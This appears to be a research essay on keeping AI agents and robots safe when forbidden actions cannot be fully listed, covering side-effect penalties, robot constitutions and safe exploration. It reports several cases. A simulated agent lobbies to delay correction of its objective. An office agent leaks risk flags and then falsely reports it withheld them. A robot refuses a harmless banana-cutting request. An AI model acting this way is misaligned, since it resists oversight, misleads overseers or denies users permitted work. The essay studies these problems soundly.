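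*Nearest unblocked strategy* gives three conditions for expecting the problem: the agent is searching for whatever achieves its goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to check all the neighbours of a banned option, and the agent lacks a full account of what people value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square can be complete because anyone can inspect all nine squares. The essay also compares such agents to businesses that respond to a new law by adopting a practice that barely complies with it.

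This argument is mostly theoretical. A commenter on a related post mentions one real case, in which Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko found new strategies close to its old ones after the organisers of a naval wargame changed the rules. An office agent built on a language model is also less single-minded than the optimiser assumed in the argument, and may well understand why the manager objected to the deletions. The argument is stronger if the company keeps training the agent to maximise gigabytes freed. An agent that keeps learning can also pick up new skills and tools, which may open routes that did not exist when the manager wrote the bans.

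The post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether an agent could learn the general rule behind a series of bans. A cleaning robot told not to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, might conclude that it should not break vases. One argument in the comments is that learning systems tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. The reply is that the simplest rule is sometimes wrong. If a person rewards the agent by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be a simpler explanation of the rewards than the rule the person had in mind.

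Correcting the list over time also requires somebody to discover each gap. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, expects the first version of any written objective to have loopholes and warns that people may not survive the discovery of some of them. The agent may also have a reason to prevent the correction. In Holtman's toy simulation, an agent runs a car factory and earns twice as much reward for a petrol car as for an electric one. The public wants to change these rewards, and the agent can build nine cars instead of ten and spend the difference on lobbying to delay the change. It did so whenever lobbying had any effect, and with enough influence it delayed the change for the factory's entire life. Holtman then added a term that compensates the agent exactly for what it loses by the change, and the lobbying stopped. The term keeps the objective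 open to correction, at least in the toy simulation, but it doesn't help people find the gaps.

### Limiting powers

Designers do not have to foresee a harm if the agent lacks the means to cause it. *Nearest unblocked strategy* similarly recommends that agents choose from a set of approved strategies rather than from everything that nobody has banned. If the office agent can spend at most £200 a day, forged invoices can cost the company no more than that each day, however the fraud works. A speed limit similarly reduces the harm the hospital robot can do in a collision. The energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed, so a 60-kilogram robot carries 67.5 joules at 1.5 metres a second but only 7.5 joules at 0.5.

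The company can withdraw the agent's permission to erase files and let it move them to a bin that empties after thirty days. If someone notices within that time that a file is missing, it can be recovered, whether it had no backup, was covered by a court order, was one of the board papers in "temp", or mattered for a reason nobody had thought of. This is probably the best single safeguard for this agent, and it doesn't require anyone to work out in advance which files matter.

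Robot makers also limit what their robots can physically do. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume work once the area is clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes combining such checks with traditional physical safety measures. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares these layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, because no single layer is a perfect barrier.

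Power limits bound only those harms that grow with the limited quantity. A speed limit does not stop the hospital robot from blocking a doorway while standing still, and a spending limit does not stop an agent from emailing the staff's medical records to a supplier. The agent could leak those records by combining two reasonable permissions, one to read staff records so it can answer payroll questions and one to write to suppliers so it can order things. The company could split the work between two agents, but this would protect the records only if the agents could not message each other. Often the useful power is also the dangerous one, since an agent that can reorganise 40,000 files can also lose them.

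Amodei and colleagues consider measuring power in general, so that designers would not have to choose limits one at a time. They suggest that a cleaning robot should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it does not plan to use the water there. One candidate measure is *empowerment*, the most information that an agent's actions can convey to the future state of the world. But a button that cuts the electricity to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. Penalising empowerment could also lead an agent to smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

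### Penalising side effects in general

Designers could instead penalise the agent for what it changes. The simplest version penalises any difference between the present state of the world and the starting state. Amodei and colleagues point out that such an agent would also resist changes it didn't cause, including those made by other people. An office agent, for example, could reduce its penalty by undoing its colleagues' edits.

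A better baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues used this baseline in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). Their measure, *relative reachability*, penalises the agent for losing access to states that it could have reached had it done nothing. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it receives a larger penalty than moving the vase to a shelf.

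*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent several auxiliary goals besides its task and penalise actions that change how well it could pursue them. Apart from a scaling factor, the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \sum_i \bigl|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\bigr|$$

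Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for the task, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action $a$ and then pursued auxiliary goal $i$ as well as possible. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight given to side effects. Because of the absolute value, AUP also penalises gains in ability, which discourages the agent from acquiring powers it doesn't need.

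Suppose the office agent earns 10 for freeing disk space and $\lambda$ is 2. The auxiliary goals are to produce last year's accounts, answer a query about an old contract and print a brochure. If the agent does nothing, it could score 8, 6 and 9 on these goals.

| Action | Scores still attainable | Penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old installation files | 8, 6, 9 | 0 | 10 |
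| Delete the accounts, with a backup | 7, 6, 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Delete the accounts, without a backup | 0, 6, 9 | 8 | −6 |

The formula separates the ruinous deletion from the routine one, even though nobody wrote a rule about accounts or backups. Turner and colleagues found that even randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent several kinds of damage in small simulated grids.

However, this calculation depends on knowing what the action will do. If the agent is 95% sure that the files have a backup, it expects to score 6.65 on the accounts goal after deleting them. The penalty is 1.35 and the total reward is 7.3, so it deletes them. Designers could prevent this by raising $\lambda$ above about 7.4, but above 10 the agent would also refuse to delete files that it knows have backups. The designers again have to decide how heavily to penalize harm without knowing what the harms are.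 In the grid experiments the agent learned the $Q_i$ by trial and error, but that method doesn't help an agent whose first error is permanent.

AUP also misses harms that don't affect the agent's own abilities. After it emails the medical records to the supplier, the office agent can produce the accounts, answer the query and print the brochure as well as before, so the penalty is zero. The designers could add an auxiliary goal about keeping the records private, but then they would be listing harms again. Relative reachability could register the leak if its description of the world included what the supplier knows. But then it would also register every ordinary email, because the supplier can't return to not having read it. More generally, what counts as a change depends on how the designers describe the state. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which can be described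 as constant or as constantly changing.

Choosing the baseline used to measure side effects is difficult too. If a robot is carrying a heavy box, suddenly doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the intact vase counts as a side effect, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Comparing each step with doing nothing from that moment on removes the incentive to put the vase back.

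### Rules in ordinary language

People manage with incomplete rules because they understand what the rules are for. A human assistant told to clear out a folder named "temp" would stop on finding board papers there. Language models may let designers rely on the same ability in machines. Sermanet and colleagues recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because nobody could program a rule written in English. Designers can now put such a rule in a model's prompt.

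Sermanet and colleagues call a set of such rules a *robot constitution* and generate many of them automatically. Given a photograph of an ordinary home or office, one model proposes a hazard, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator adds it to the picture. The first model then describes several situations that fit the picture, writes good and bad instructions for each, and drafts rules that forbid the bad ones. A further step generates cases where a rule gives the wrong result and amends the rule. For example, Asimov's First Law would stop a robot surgeon from making the first cut, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

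Researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with 339 constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark, which compares a model's judgements about whether instructions are undesirable with human judgements. Guessing scores about 50%. In a second round, the prompt told the model to swap its notions of good and bad while still obeying its constitution.

| Constitution | Normal prompt | Hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
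| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Good Person", two lines, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The longest constitution tested, at about 298,000 characters, beat having no constitution by only 4.1 points under the normal prompt. Part of that gap may come from the wording, since the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. The two-line constitution did slightly better than the longest one. Most of the performance under normal conditions therefore seems to come from the model's own judgement, with the detailed rules mattering mainly when something has corrupted that judgement. Even with the best constitutions, the model got more than one question in ten wrong, but the benchmark concentrates on hazards and so does not measure how often a robot would err in a day's work.

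A list can also block safe actions. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let a person cut a banana because one of its rules was to protect fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no perfect constitution exists and that a model needs common sense to apply one. If the model that interprets the rules keeps learning, the rules' effect can change while their text stays the same. Sermanet and colleagues propose putting the constitution in a separate, guarded module that checks every command. In a small test on seven dangerous driving situations, such a checker caught every bad command with some constitutions. It also caught every one without a constitution when the prompt asked it to reason step by step and ignore claims that the scene was fictional.

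Newer models do better, but the remaining problems are similar. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, extended the benchmark to video and to the limits of particular robots. For example, a model might learn that each of its arms can carry 10 kilograms and then have to point out the objects it may lift. According to *ARC* (2026), a paper on governing deployed robots, this work found three gaps: models understood danger better in text than in video, none reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific body, and the small models that run on the robot itself scored below the large ones. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, follows safety instructions better than its predecessor did. It was released with another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada says measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands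 and asks for human help when it is uncertain. *ARC* argues that passing such tests does not settle what a given robot may do at a given site, so a hospital, for example, would still have to decide that for itself.

The evidence for office agents is thinner and less encouraging. TinyFish's *it did the job perfectly and leaked anyway*, a second-hand account in a newsletter, describes tests in which two government safety institutes gave three leading agents twelve workplace scenarios. Between 15% and 35% of runs at one institute, and between 16.7% and 58.3% at the other, were both fully correct and fully safe. In one run, the model noted that internal risk flags must not reach the customer, sent them anyway, and reported that it had withheld them. Wording the rule better would not have helped in that run, because the model had already interpreted it correctly.

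### Treating the written objective as evidence

The last reply keeps the incomplete list but changes how the agent reads it. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose that an agent should treat its written objective as evidence about what the designer wanted. Designers choose an objective with certain situations in mind, and it is reliable mainly in those situations. If $\tilde{w}$ is the written objective, $\tilde{M}$ the environment the designer had in mind and $w$ a candidate for the true objective, Bayes' rule gives

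$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M})\,P(w)$$

The probability $P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M})$ is high when an agent following the written objective $\tilde{w}$ in the design environment $\tilde{M}$ behaves in a way that scores well under $w$. Candidates for $w$ that agree in the design environment but differ elsewhere fit the evidence equally well, so the agent remains uncertain between them.

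Suppose the manager wrote "one point per gigabyte freed" after testing the office agent on a drive full of duplicates. The agent now finds five gigabytes of signed contracts. Read literally, the objective gives 5 points for deleting them. But the test drive held no contracts, so the objective is no evidence of their value. If the agent starts with even a 1% belief that deleting them would lose 1,000 points, and a 99% belief that it would gain 5, the expected value of deleting them is $0.99 \times 5 - 0.01 \times 1000 = -5.05$, so it leaves them alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in a small grid world whose designer had considered grass and dirt but never lava. An agent that inferred a range of possible objectives and planned for the bad ones mostly avoided the lava, even though it had no rule about lava.

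This approach comes closer than the other replies to covering dangers that nobody foresaw, but it depends on the agent noticing that something is new. If the test drive had contained contracts that all happened to be duplicates, the agent would have reason to conclude that contracts are safe to delete. The hospital robot could likewise conclude that a doorway is safe after finding it empty on a hundred trips. The designers must also supply the candidate objectives, and the agent won't hesitate at a danger that none of them can express. And an agent that plans for the worst avoids everything unfamiliar, including the faster corridor, so unless it can ask somebody, it gives up exploring where it would learn most.

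### Which harms can be specified

None of these replies makes a list complete for an agent that can act freely throughout an office or a hospital. Some harms can still be specified in advance, and it is possible to say roughly which.

| Harm | What software must check beforehand | Can designers specify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot enters the emergency department | Its position on a map | Yes |
| Agent spends more than £200 in a day | A running total | Yes, if all payments go through one account |
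| Agent destroys a file for good | Whether the command erases or overwrites anything | Yes, if the system keeps old versions out of its reach |
| Agent reveals private facts in its own words | What the text implies and who may know it | Only in part |
| Robot delays an emergency team | What is about to happen in the corridor | Only in part |

Whether a list of unsafe actions can be complete depends most on whether software can detect a sign of the harm before the agent acts. Software can read a position or a sum of money directly, but it needs a model to interpret an email, and the model may misread it. It also matters whether every route to the harm passes through a single point that the designers control. If all payments go through one account, a limit there stops even tricks that nobody has imagined, but private information can leave in an attachment, a summary or a helpful answer to a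 question. Designers can check every route in noughts and crosses, and they can at least model every way the level in a hot-water tank can change.

The agent also has to be able to do its job within the limits. A cooling program can save energy within a narrow temperature range, but an office agent that is not allowed to contact anyone is of little use to a sales department. If mistakes are recoverable, people can start with a rough list and improve it as failures occur. A rule against an irreversible harm has to be right before the first failure. It therefore makes sense to concentrate on the few irreversible harms that have a clear sign and a single point of control, and to make as many of the others as possible recoverable through recycle bins, backups and approval steps.

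## Can an agent stay inside a known safe region while it learns?

Designers who cannot list every dangerous action can instead confine the agent to a few actions they know to be safe and let it add others as evidence comes in. The *safe set* is the collection of states or settings that current evidence shows are safe to try. Everything outside it stays forbidden, including dangers nobody has thought of. But the agent has to judge whether a new setting is safe before trying it, and it can do so only if the designers have assumed something about how safety varies between settings.

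### Extending the set one measurement at a time

Suppose the hospital wants its robot to drive faster. At 1.0 m/s the robot takes the tightest corner on its route with 0.50 m of clearance, and the hospital requires at least 0.10 m. The engineers assume that clearance falls by at most 0.8 m for each extra metre per second. The robot can lose up to 0.40 m of clearance, which allows an extra 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5 m/s, so the engineers certify every speed up to 1.5 m/s.

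The robot then drives at 1.5 m/s and measures a clearance of 0.34 m. It now has 0.24 m to spare, and 0.24 / 0.8 = 0.3, so the limit rises to 1.8 m/s. In general, an untested setting $x$ joins the safe set if some setting $z$ already in the set satisfies

$$f(z) - L\,d(x,z) \ge h$$

Here $f(z)$ is the measured safety of $z$, $d(x,z)$ is the distance between the two settings, $h$ is the minimum acceptable safety, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which safety can change.

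Now suppose the wheels begin to lose grip just above 1.5 m/s, and clearance then falls by 2.0 m for each extra metre per second. It drops below the minimum at 1.62 m/s and reaches zero at 1.67, so the robot hits the wall at a speed inside its certified region. The robot had no warning from its measurements, because clearance had fallen by only 0.32 m per m/s between 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, well under the assumed maximum of 0.8.

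If the engineers had set $L$ to 2.0, the measurement at 1.5 m/s would have certified speeds only up to 1.62 m/s. The robot would also have learned more slowly, since its first step would have taken it only to 1.2 m/s. The engineers have to choose $L$ from what they know about wheels and floors, because the robot cannot learn how sharply safety drops at higher speeds without driving that fast.

### A margin for uncertainty

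Real measurements are noisy, and the robot may take the same corner slightly differently each time. Many researchers therefore predict safety with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that fits a curve to the measurements and attaches an uncertainty to every point on it. The uncertainty is small near settings the agent has tried and grows further away. A setting joins the safe set when its predicted safety, less a margin for uncertainty, reaches the threshold:

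$$\mu(x) - k\,\sigma(x) \ge h$$

The cautious estimate is $\mu(x) - k\sigma(x)$, where $\mu(x)$ is the model's prediction, $\sigma(x)$ is its standard deviation, and $k$ is the number of standard deviations of margin the designers want. Suppose $k$ is 3. If the model predicts a clearance of 0.31 m at 1.6 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, the cautious estimate is 0.16 m and the speed counts as safe. If it predicts 0.25 m at 1.8 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.08 m, the cautious estimate is only 0.01 m and the speed is excluded. Driving at 1.6 m/s may reduce the uncertainty at 1.8 m/s enough to allow that speed later.

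The agent must also decide which safe setting to try next. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced an algorithm for this, called SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. SafeOpt considers safe settings that might beat the best found so far and those whose measurement might enlarge the safe set. It picks whichever of these has the most uncertain result, so it may try a setting that isn't expected to perform well. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a small four-rotor aircraft, starting from one set of controller parameters known to be safe.

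Sui and colleagues proved that SafeOpt converges to the best setting reachable under the safety constraint, and they tested it on film recommendations and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. In spinal cord stimulation, the patient's comfort sets the limit, and a slightly stronger current would probably feel only slightly worse.

A Gaussian process still relies on an assumption about smoothness. One of its parameters, the length-scale, determines how far each measurement influences predictions at nearby points. If it is too long, the model will be as overconfident about 1.8 m/s as the engineers were. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* argues that the usual methods add another critical parameter, and proposes choosing trials directly from the model's predictions instead. Designers then have one less parameter to set, but the length-scale still matters.

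### Keeping a way back

A robot that speeds up can slow down again, but it may not be able to leave a place it has entered. Every spot in a hospital basement might be safe to stand in, but if the door locks behind a robot, the robot may be stuck there until somebody finds it.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines an exploration policy as safe at level $\delta$ if an agent recalled at a random time can return to its starting state with probability at least $\delta$. This probability accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

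Moldovan and Abbeel's definition requires one return policy that works across the possible worlds with the required probability, rather than a different policy for each world. Suppose the robot knows that one of two corridors leads back from the basement and the other ends in a flight of stairs, but doesn't know which is which. A way back exists in either case, but the robot can't be sure of taking it.

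Averaging over the possible worlds is also misleading. If a door is equally likely to be always open or always locked, then in the averaged model it opens on half of all attempts, and the robot can keep trying until it gets through. In the real hospital, there is a 50% chance that the robot never will.

Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel instead use a stricter safety requirement that a computer can check efficiently. Any policy that meets it is safe at the required level, but the method also rejects some safe policies.

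They tested it on a simulated Mars rover exploring an area of 2 km by 1 km. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater it could never leave. The score was how much the rover had reduced uncertainty about the terrain's height after 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
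| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover using the averaged model with a requirement of 0.98 did just as badly. Among the safe explorers, a looser requirement produced a much better map, but a requirement of 0.70 allows up to a 30% chance of losing the rover. A requirement of 1.0 was impossible, since the rover could never be certain about terrain it had not seen.

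Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined the return-path requirement with SafeOpt's growing safe set. A state joins the set only if it passes the uncertainty test and the agent can reach it safely and get back to the previous safe set. The agent then takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain state that might enlarge the set. The starting set can be a single state if the agent has an action that keeps it there.

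Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) extended guarantees of this kind to continuous motion in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*. They used a Lyapunov function, a quantity that, like energy, shrinks as a system settles. If the agent can show that this quantity will keep falling from a given state, it knows it can recover from there. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the method needed manual resets at every time step and a division of the state space into cells, which becomes impractical for complicated machines.

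### When the robot does not land where it aimed

Many safe-set methods also assume that an action has one predictable result. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Before the robot moves, it checks every place where it might end up after a skid. Each place must be safe according to a Gaussian process, and the robot must be able to get back from it even if it skids again. The method requires the probability of each kind of skid in advance.

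In the first test, a simulated robot crossed eight maps containing hazards such as craters, across 80 trials. Each move went as intended with probability 0.35; otherwise, the robot skidded diagonally to one side. The baseline was GoOSE, an earlier algorithm that ignores skids. Shinde and colleagues let GoOSE replan whenever the next intended step looked unsafe.

| Test | Method | Reached the goal | Broke the safety limit |
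|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of positions | Earlier algorithm | 35% | 65% |
| Grid of positions | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous positions | Earlier algorithm | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| Continuous positions | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| Continuous positions | The same, with a shrinking margin | 88.5% | 9.9% |

The grid version, which has the full return guarantee, got the perfect score. On continuous positions, the researchers dropped that guarantee to keep the computation manageable, and they attribute the violations mainly to poorly chosen parameters in the Gaussian process. In about 23% of the continuous runs, the robot stayed within the limit but didn't reach the goal. In the last row, the robot cuts its margin by 1% each time it finds nowhere new to go, down to a minimum of 1.45 standard deviations. More runs then succeed, but more also fail dangerously. If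 the errors follow a bell curve, a margin of 1.45 leaves roughly a 7% chance that a setting at the edge of the safe set is unsafe. A hospital would want a person to decide whether to accept that trade-off, and Shinde and colleagues allow for this.

In another experiment, a robot arm had to push past containers that looked alike but differed in weight and balance, without tipping any of them too far. In 55 simulated trials, one version of the method reached the far side 76% of the time with no violations, while the earlier algorithm reached it 36% of the time and broke the tipping limit in 51% of trials. On a real arm, with crisp tubes weighted with rocks and foam, the method succeeded in both arrangements tried. The hardware test compared it only with driving the arm straight at the goal, so the test shows little more than that the method runs on real equipment.

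### Handing over to a cautious policy

Supplying cautious behavior is often easier than mapping out safe states. Wendl and colleagues assume the agent has a *prior policy* that is safe but performs poorly. Developers might train this policy in a simulator or on recorded data. The agent follows a more ambitious policy and switches to the prior one before it runs out of room for error.

At each step, it adds up the cost incurred so far and a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the proposed action and then behaves cautiously for the rest of the episode. It goes ahead if

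$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) < d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far, $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the estimate of future cost and $d$ is the budget. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty, so unfamiliar actions look more expensive. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 6. Ignoring the discount, it may take an action with an estimated future cost of 3, but for one with an estimate of 5 it hands over to the prior policy.

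The agent practises less cautious behaviour in a world model learned from its own experience. A practice run ends wherever the cautious prior policy would have taken over, and the agent receives only the reward expected from that policy. It therefore learns routes that do better than the prior policy without triggering it. As the model improves, the estimates become less pessimistic and the agent hands control to the prior policy less often.

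In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the prior policy with incorrect physics and then let the agent learn with the correct physics. Their method was the only one of the four compared that stayed within its budget in every task. They also ran it on a small remote-controlled race car that had to get round three tyres, making decisions 60 times a second. Over five repetitions, the car ended up earning about twice the reward of its prior policy and stayed within its budget throughout training.

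The proof bounds only the *expected* cost of each episode, with high probability, so a single episode can still exceed the limit, as with any limit on averages. The method also resets the agent after every episode. The hospital robot has to learn from one continuous run without resets, which Wendl and colleagues list as an open problem.

### Limiting how far behaviour can change

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, also begin with a safe policy, but they need neither a map of safe states nor a model of the world. Their method uses a record of what the safe policy did and how often harm followed. The agent has also trained a new policy, which should perform better but might be dangerous. The method blends the two by capping how much more likely any action can become:

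$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\bigl(\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the situation, $a$ is the action and $\beta$ is the cap. The agent behaves like the old policy when the cap is very small and like the new policy when it is very large.

Suppose the office agent has answered suppliers' questions with a short summary 90% of the time and a full spreadsheet 10% of the time. The summaries never caused trouble, but 5% of the spreadsheets contained an error that a colleague had to correct. The new policy would send spreadsheets 80% of the time, so the expected rate of trouble would be 4% of replies, above the 2.5% the company tolerates. With a cap of 2, the weight on spreadsheets falls from 0.8 to 0.2, equal to the weight on summaries. The agent then sends each half the time, which lowers the expected rate of trouble to 2.5%.

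The calculation works because the agent knows how its own behaviour will change, even though it doesn't know how suppliers will react. But an agent that tests many caps and picks the boldest one that looks safe will tend to pick one whose risk it has underestimated. To deal with this, Prinster and colleagues start with the smallest cap, move upwards and stop before the first one that fails. They also count one imaginary extra action as harmful. Their guarantee still allows the risk to exceed the tolerance by a small amount, which depends on how much the chosen cap would move if one observation changed.

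One experiment used a tiny language model, with 14 million parameters, to propose sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial problem that mimics the design of biological molecules. A sequence that broke the problem's rules counted as a violation. The cap kept the violation rate near the chosen tolerance, whereas more than 80% of proposals soon became invalid without it. Tolerances above 60% led to slightly better designs than no cap, because the model wasted fewer attempts. In another test, a program chose which records to learn from in three datasets and kept violations to the 20% allowed. The paper's experiment on medical questions tests a related way of filtering out false claims, not capping a policy.

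Tolerances of 20% or 60% were sensible there because an invalid string of symbols hurts nobody. Guarding against rare, serious harms takes far more data. If all $n$ recorded actions were harmless and count equally, the imaginary harmful action still puts the estimated risk at $1/(n+1)$. A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires at least 9,999 recorded actions, and more once the new policy departs from the old. Even then, the guarantee is an average over situations, so it gives little assurance that a particular email to a supplier is safe.

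### What the office agent has to go on

The speed example needed a safe starting policy, a safety signal the robot could measure, a known threshold and smooth change between settings. All four are plausible for speed and clearance. The office agent more or less has a safe starting policy, since it can begin by drafting emails for approval or by doing only what it has done for months without complaint. But it may have made mistakes in those months that nobody noticed. An agent with no safe starting policy needs some other source of help, such as a person it can ask.

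A warning signal is harder to find for an agent that sends email. The robot can measure its clearance shrinking from 50 cm to 34 cm, but an email does not come measurably closer to a breach of confidence before it becomes one. The company might have reviewers score each draft for sensitivity, which would give the agent near misses to learn from. This would take a good deal of the reviewers' time, and the company would still need to set a threshold for the scores. The method of Prinster and colleagues instead requires a tolerated rate of harm. That is easier to state, but the method still depends on knowing which past actions caused harm, and the log will show a successful reply even if a supplier quietly copies the staff's medical records.

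The assumption that safety changes smoothly fails most clearly. A workbook of orders that is safe to send becomes unsafe when someone adds a sheet of medical records, yet the two versions are close together by almost any measure of distance between files. If the company sets $L$ high enough to allow for such jumps, no new email will qualify as safe, and if it sets $L$ lower, the safe set will include the email that leaks the records. Capping the policy avoids this problem because it requires smoothness only in the agent's own behaviour, so it fits the office agent better than the other methods, at least for frequent mistakes that a colleague can correct. However, the company would need the probability that the model assigns to each action before and after learning, which the customer of a hosted model may not be able to see.

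A cautious fallback policy helps less with office work than with driving on a racetrack. On the track, danger builds up over many steps, so the car can brake when a tyre gets too close to the edge. An office agent can cause harm in a single step, for example by sending a spreadsheet it shouldn't have, and switching to a more careful policy afterwards doesn't undo that.

Some office work does fit the pattern. The agent might move ten files at a time, check for broken links, and then move twenty at a time, then forty. It could raise its discounts in small steps while checking the margin on each sale. In both cases, harm grows with a number the agent controls, and a mistake near the boundary is small.

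A safe set can go out of date, just as a shield's model can, and it will not shrink unless the robot measures again. Prinster and colleagues assume that the mix of situations stays stable and advise recalibrating if it shifts. An agent that keeps learning for years would have to spend some of its time rechecking what it has already certified.

### Safe regions out of reach

A safe region may lie beyond an unsafe one. Suppose the robot's trolley wobbles badly between 1.6 and 1.9 m/s but runs straight again at 2.0. The robot will extend its safe set to just below 1.6 and stop there. It can't establish that 2.0 is safe by testing the speeds it is allowed to test, because the assumed loss of clearance accumulates across the whole gap. For this reason, SafeOpt guarantees only the best setting *reachable* through safe ones. The office agent would face the same obstacle if the company's files would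 be better off in a new document system. The old and new arrangements would both work, but half the links would be broken when only half the files had been moved.

An agent with a budget for harm can sometimes cross an unsafe region to reach a better safe one. If the wobble only scuffs a few walls, an agent that is allowed some scuffs may pass through it and find the better speed, whereas a strict ban would keep it out. Wendl and colleagues accordingly prove a stronger result than SafeOpt's, that their agent approaches the best policy within its budget, given their assumptions about noise and smoothness. An agent can't use this approach when the harm in between is irreversible. *GoSafe* (2021) extends SafeOpt to look for the best safe policy overall, not only the best one connected to the starting point.

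People can also supply a second starting point. An engineer could test the trolley at 2.0 m/s in an empty hall, and the company could copy its files into the new system and check the links before anyone depends on them. But someone would first have to suspect that the better region exists, because the agent's measurements stop at the speed where the wobble begins.

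## What can be guaranteed when a mistake cannot be undone?

An agent that extends a safe set needs a safe starting point, such as a speed, a patch of ground or a cautious policy. Mathematicians have shown that if an agent has no such starting point and some of its mistakes will be permanent, almost nothing can be guaranteed about its behaviour without outside help. Help makes much stronger guarantees possible, but they depend on assumptions that would be hard to meet in a hospital or an office.

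### Heaven or Hell

Suppose the hospital robot starts work in front of two identical doors. One leads to a part of the building where it will earn a reward of 1 at every step forever. The other locks behind it, and it will earn 0 forever. The robot can find out which door is which only by going through one. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

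If the robot chooses the left door with probability $p$, it ends up in Hell with probability $p$ when Hell is on the left and $1-p$ when Hell is on the right. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more. So whatever rule the robot follows, and however intelligent it is, there is a possible hospital in which it has at least a 50% chance of ruining itself.

Researchers usually state guarantees about learning in terms of *regret*, the total reward a reference policy would have earned minus what the agent earned while learning. They want regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps $T$, so that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. In Heaven or Hell, a policy that knows the right door earns about $T$, so the agent's expected regret in the worse of the two hospitals is at least about $T/2$, and the average per step stays at about $1/2$ or higher. Kosoy (2019) points out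 in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that traps cause this failure even when the agent knows that its world is one of a finite list.

Guarantees usually depend on the assumption that every mistake can be undone, either because the agent can be reset or because every state always remains reachable. A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. By that measure, an agent permanently trapped in a bad state performs perfectly, since no available action would earn more reward.

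Other researchers give the agent prior knowledge, such as an exact safety rule or a policy known to be safe. Shields and safe sets rely on such knowledge. The least common approach, according to Plaut and colleagues, lets the agent ask a *mentor*, a person or trusted system that shows it what to do. The robot could then ask a porter which door to take, and avoid Hell without visiting it.

### Why a low average is not enough

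Low average regret would be a poor measure of safety even if the agent could always achieve it, because small risks accumulate, as they did for random exploration. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only about a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps. With a 99.99% chance at each step, it has about a 90% chance.

An agent's average mistake rate can fall while its risk of doing irreparable harm rises. Suppose an agent makes $\sqrt{T}$ mistakes in $T$ steps, and each mistake has a 1% chance of doing irreparable harm. Over 10,000 steps, it makes 100 mistakes, a rate of 1%, and has a 37% chance of avoiding irreparable harm. Over a million steps, it makes 1,000 mistakes, a rate of 0.1%, but its chance of avoiding irreparable harm is about 0.004%.

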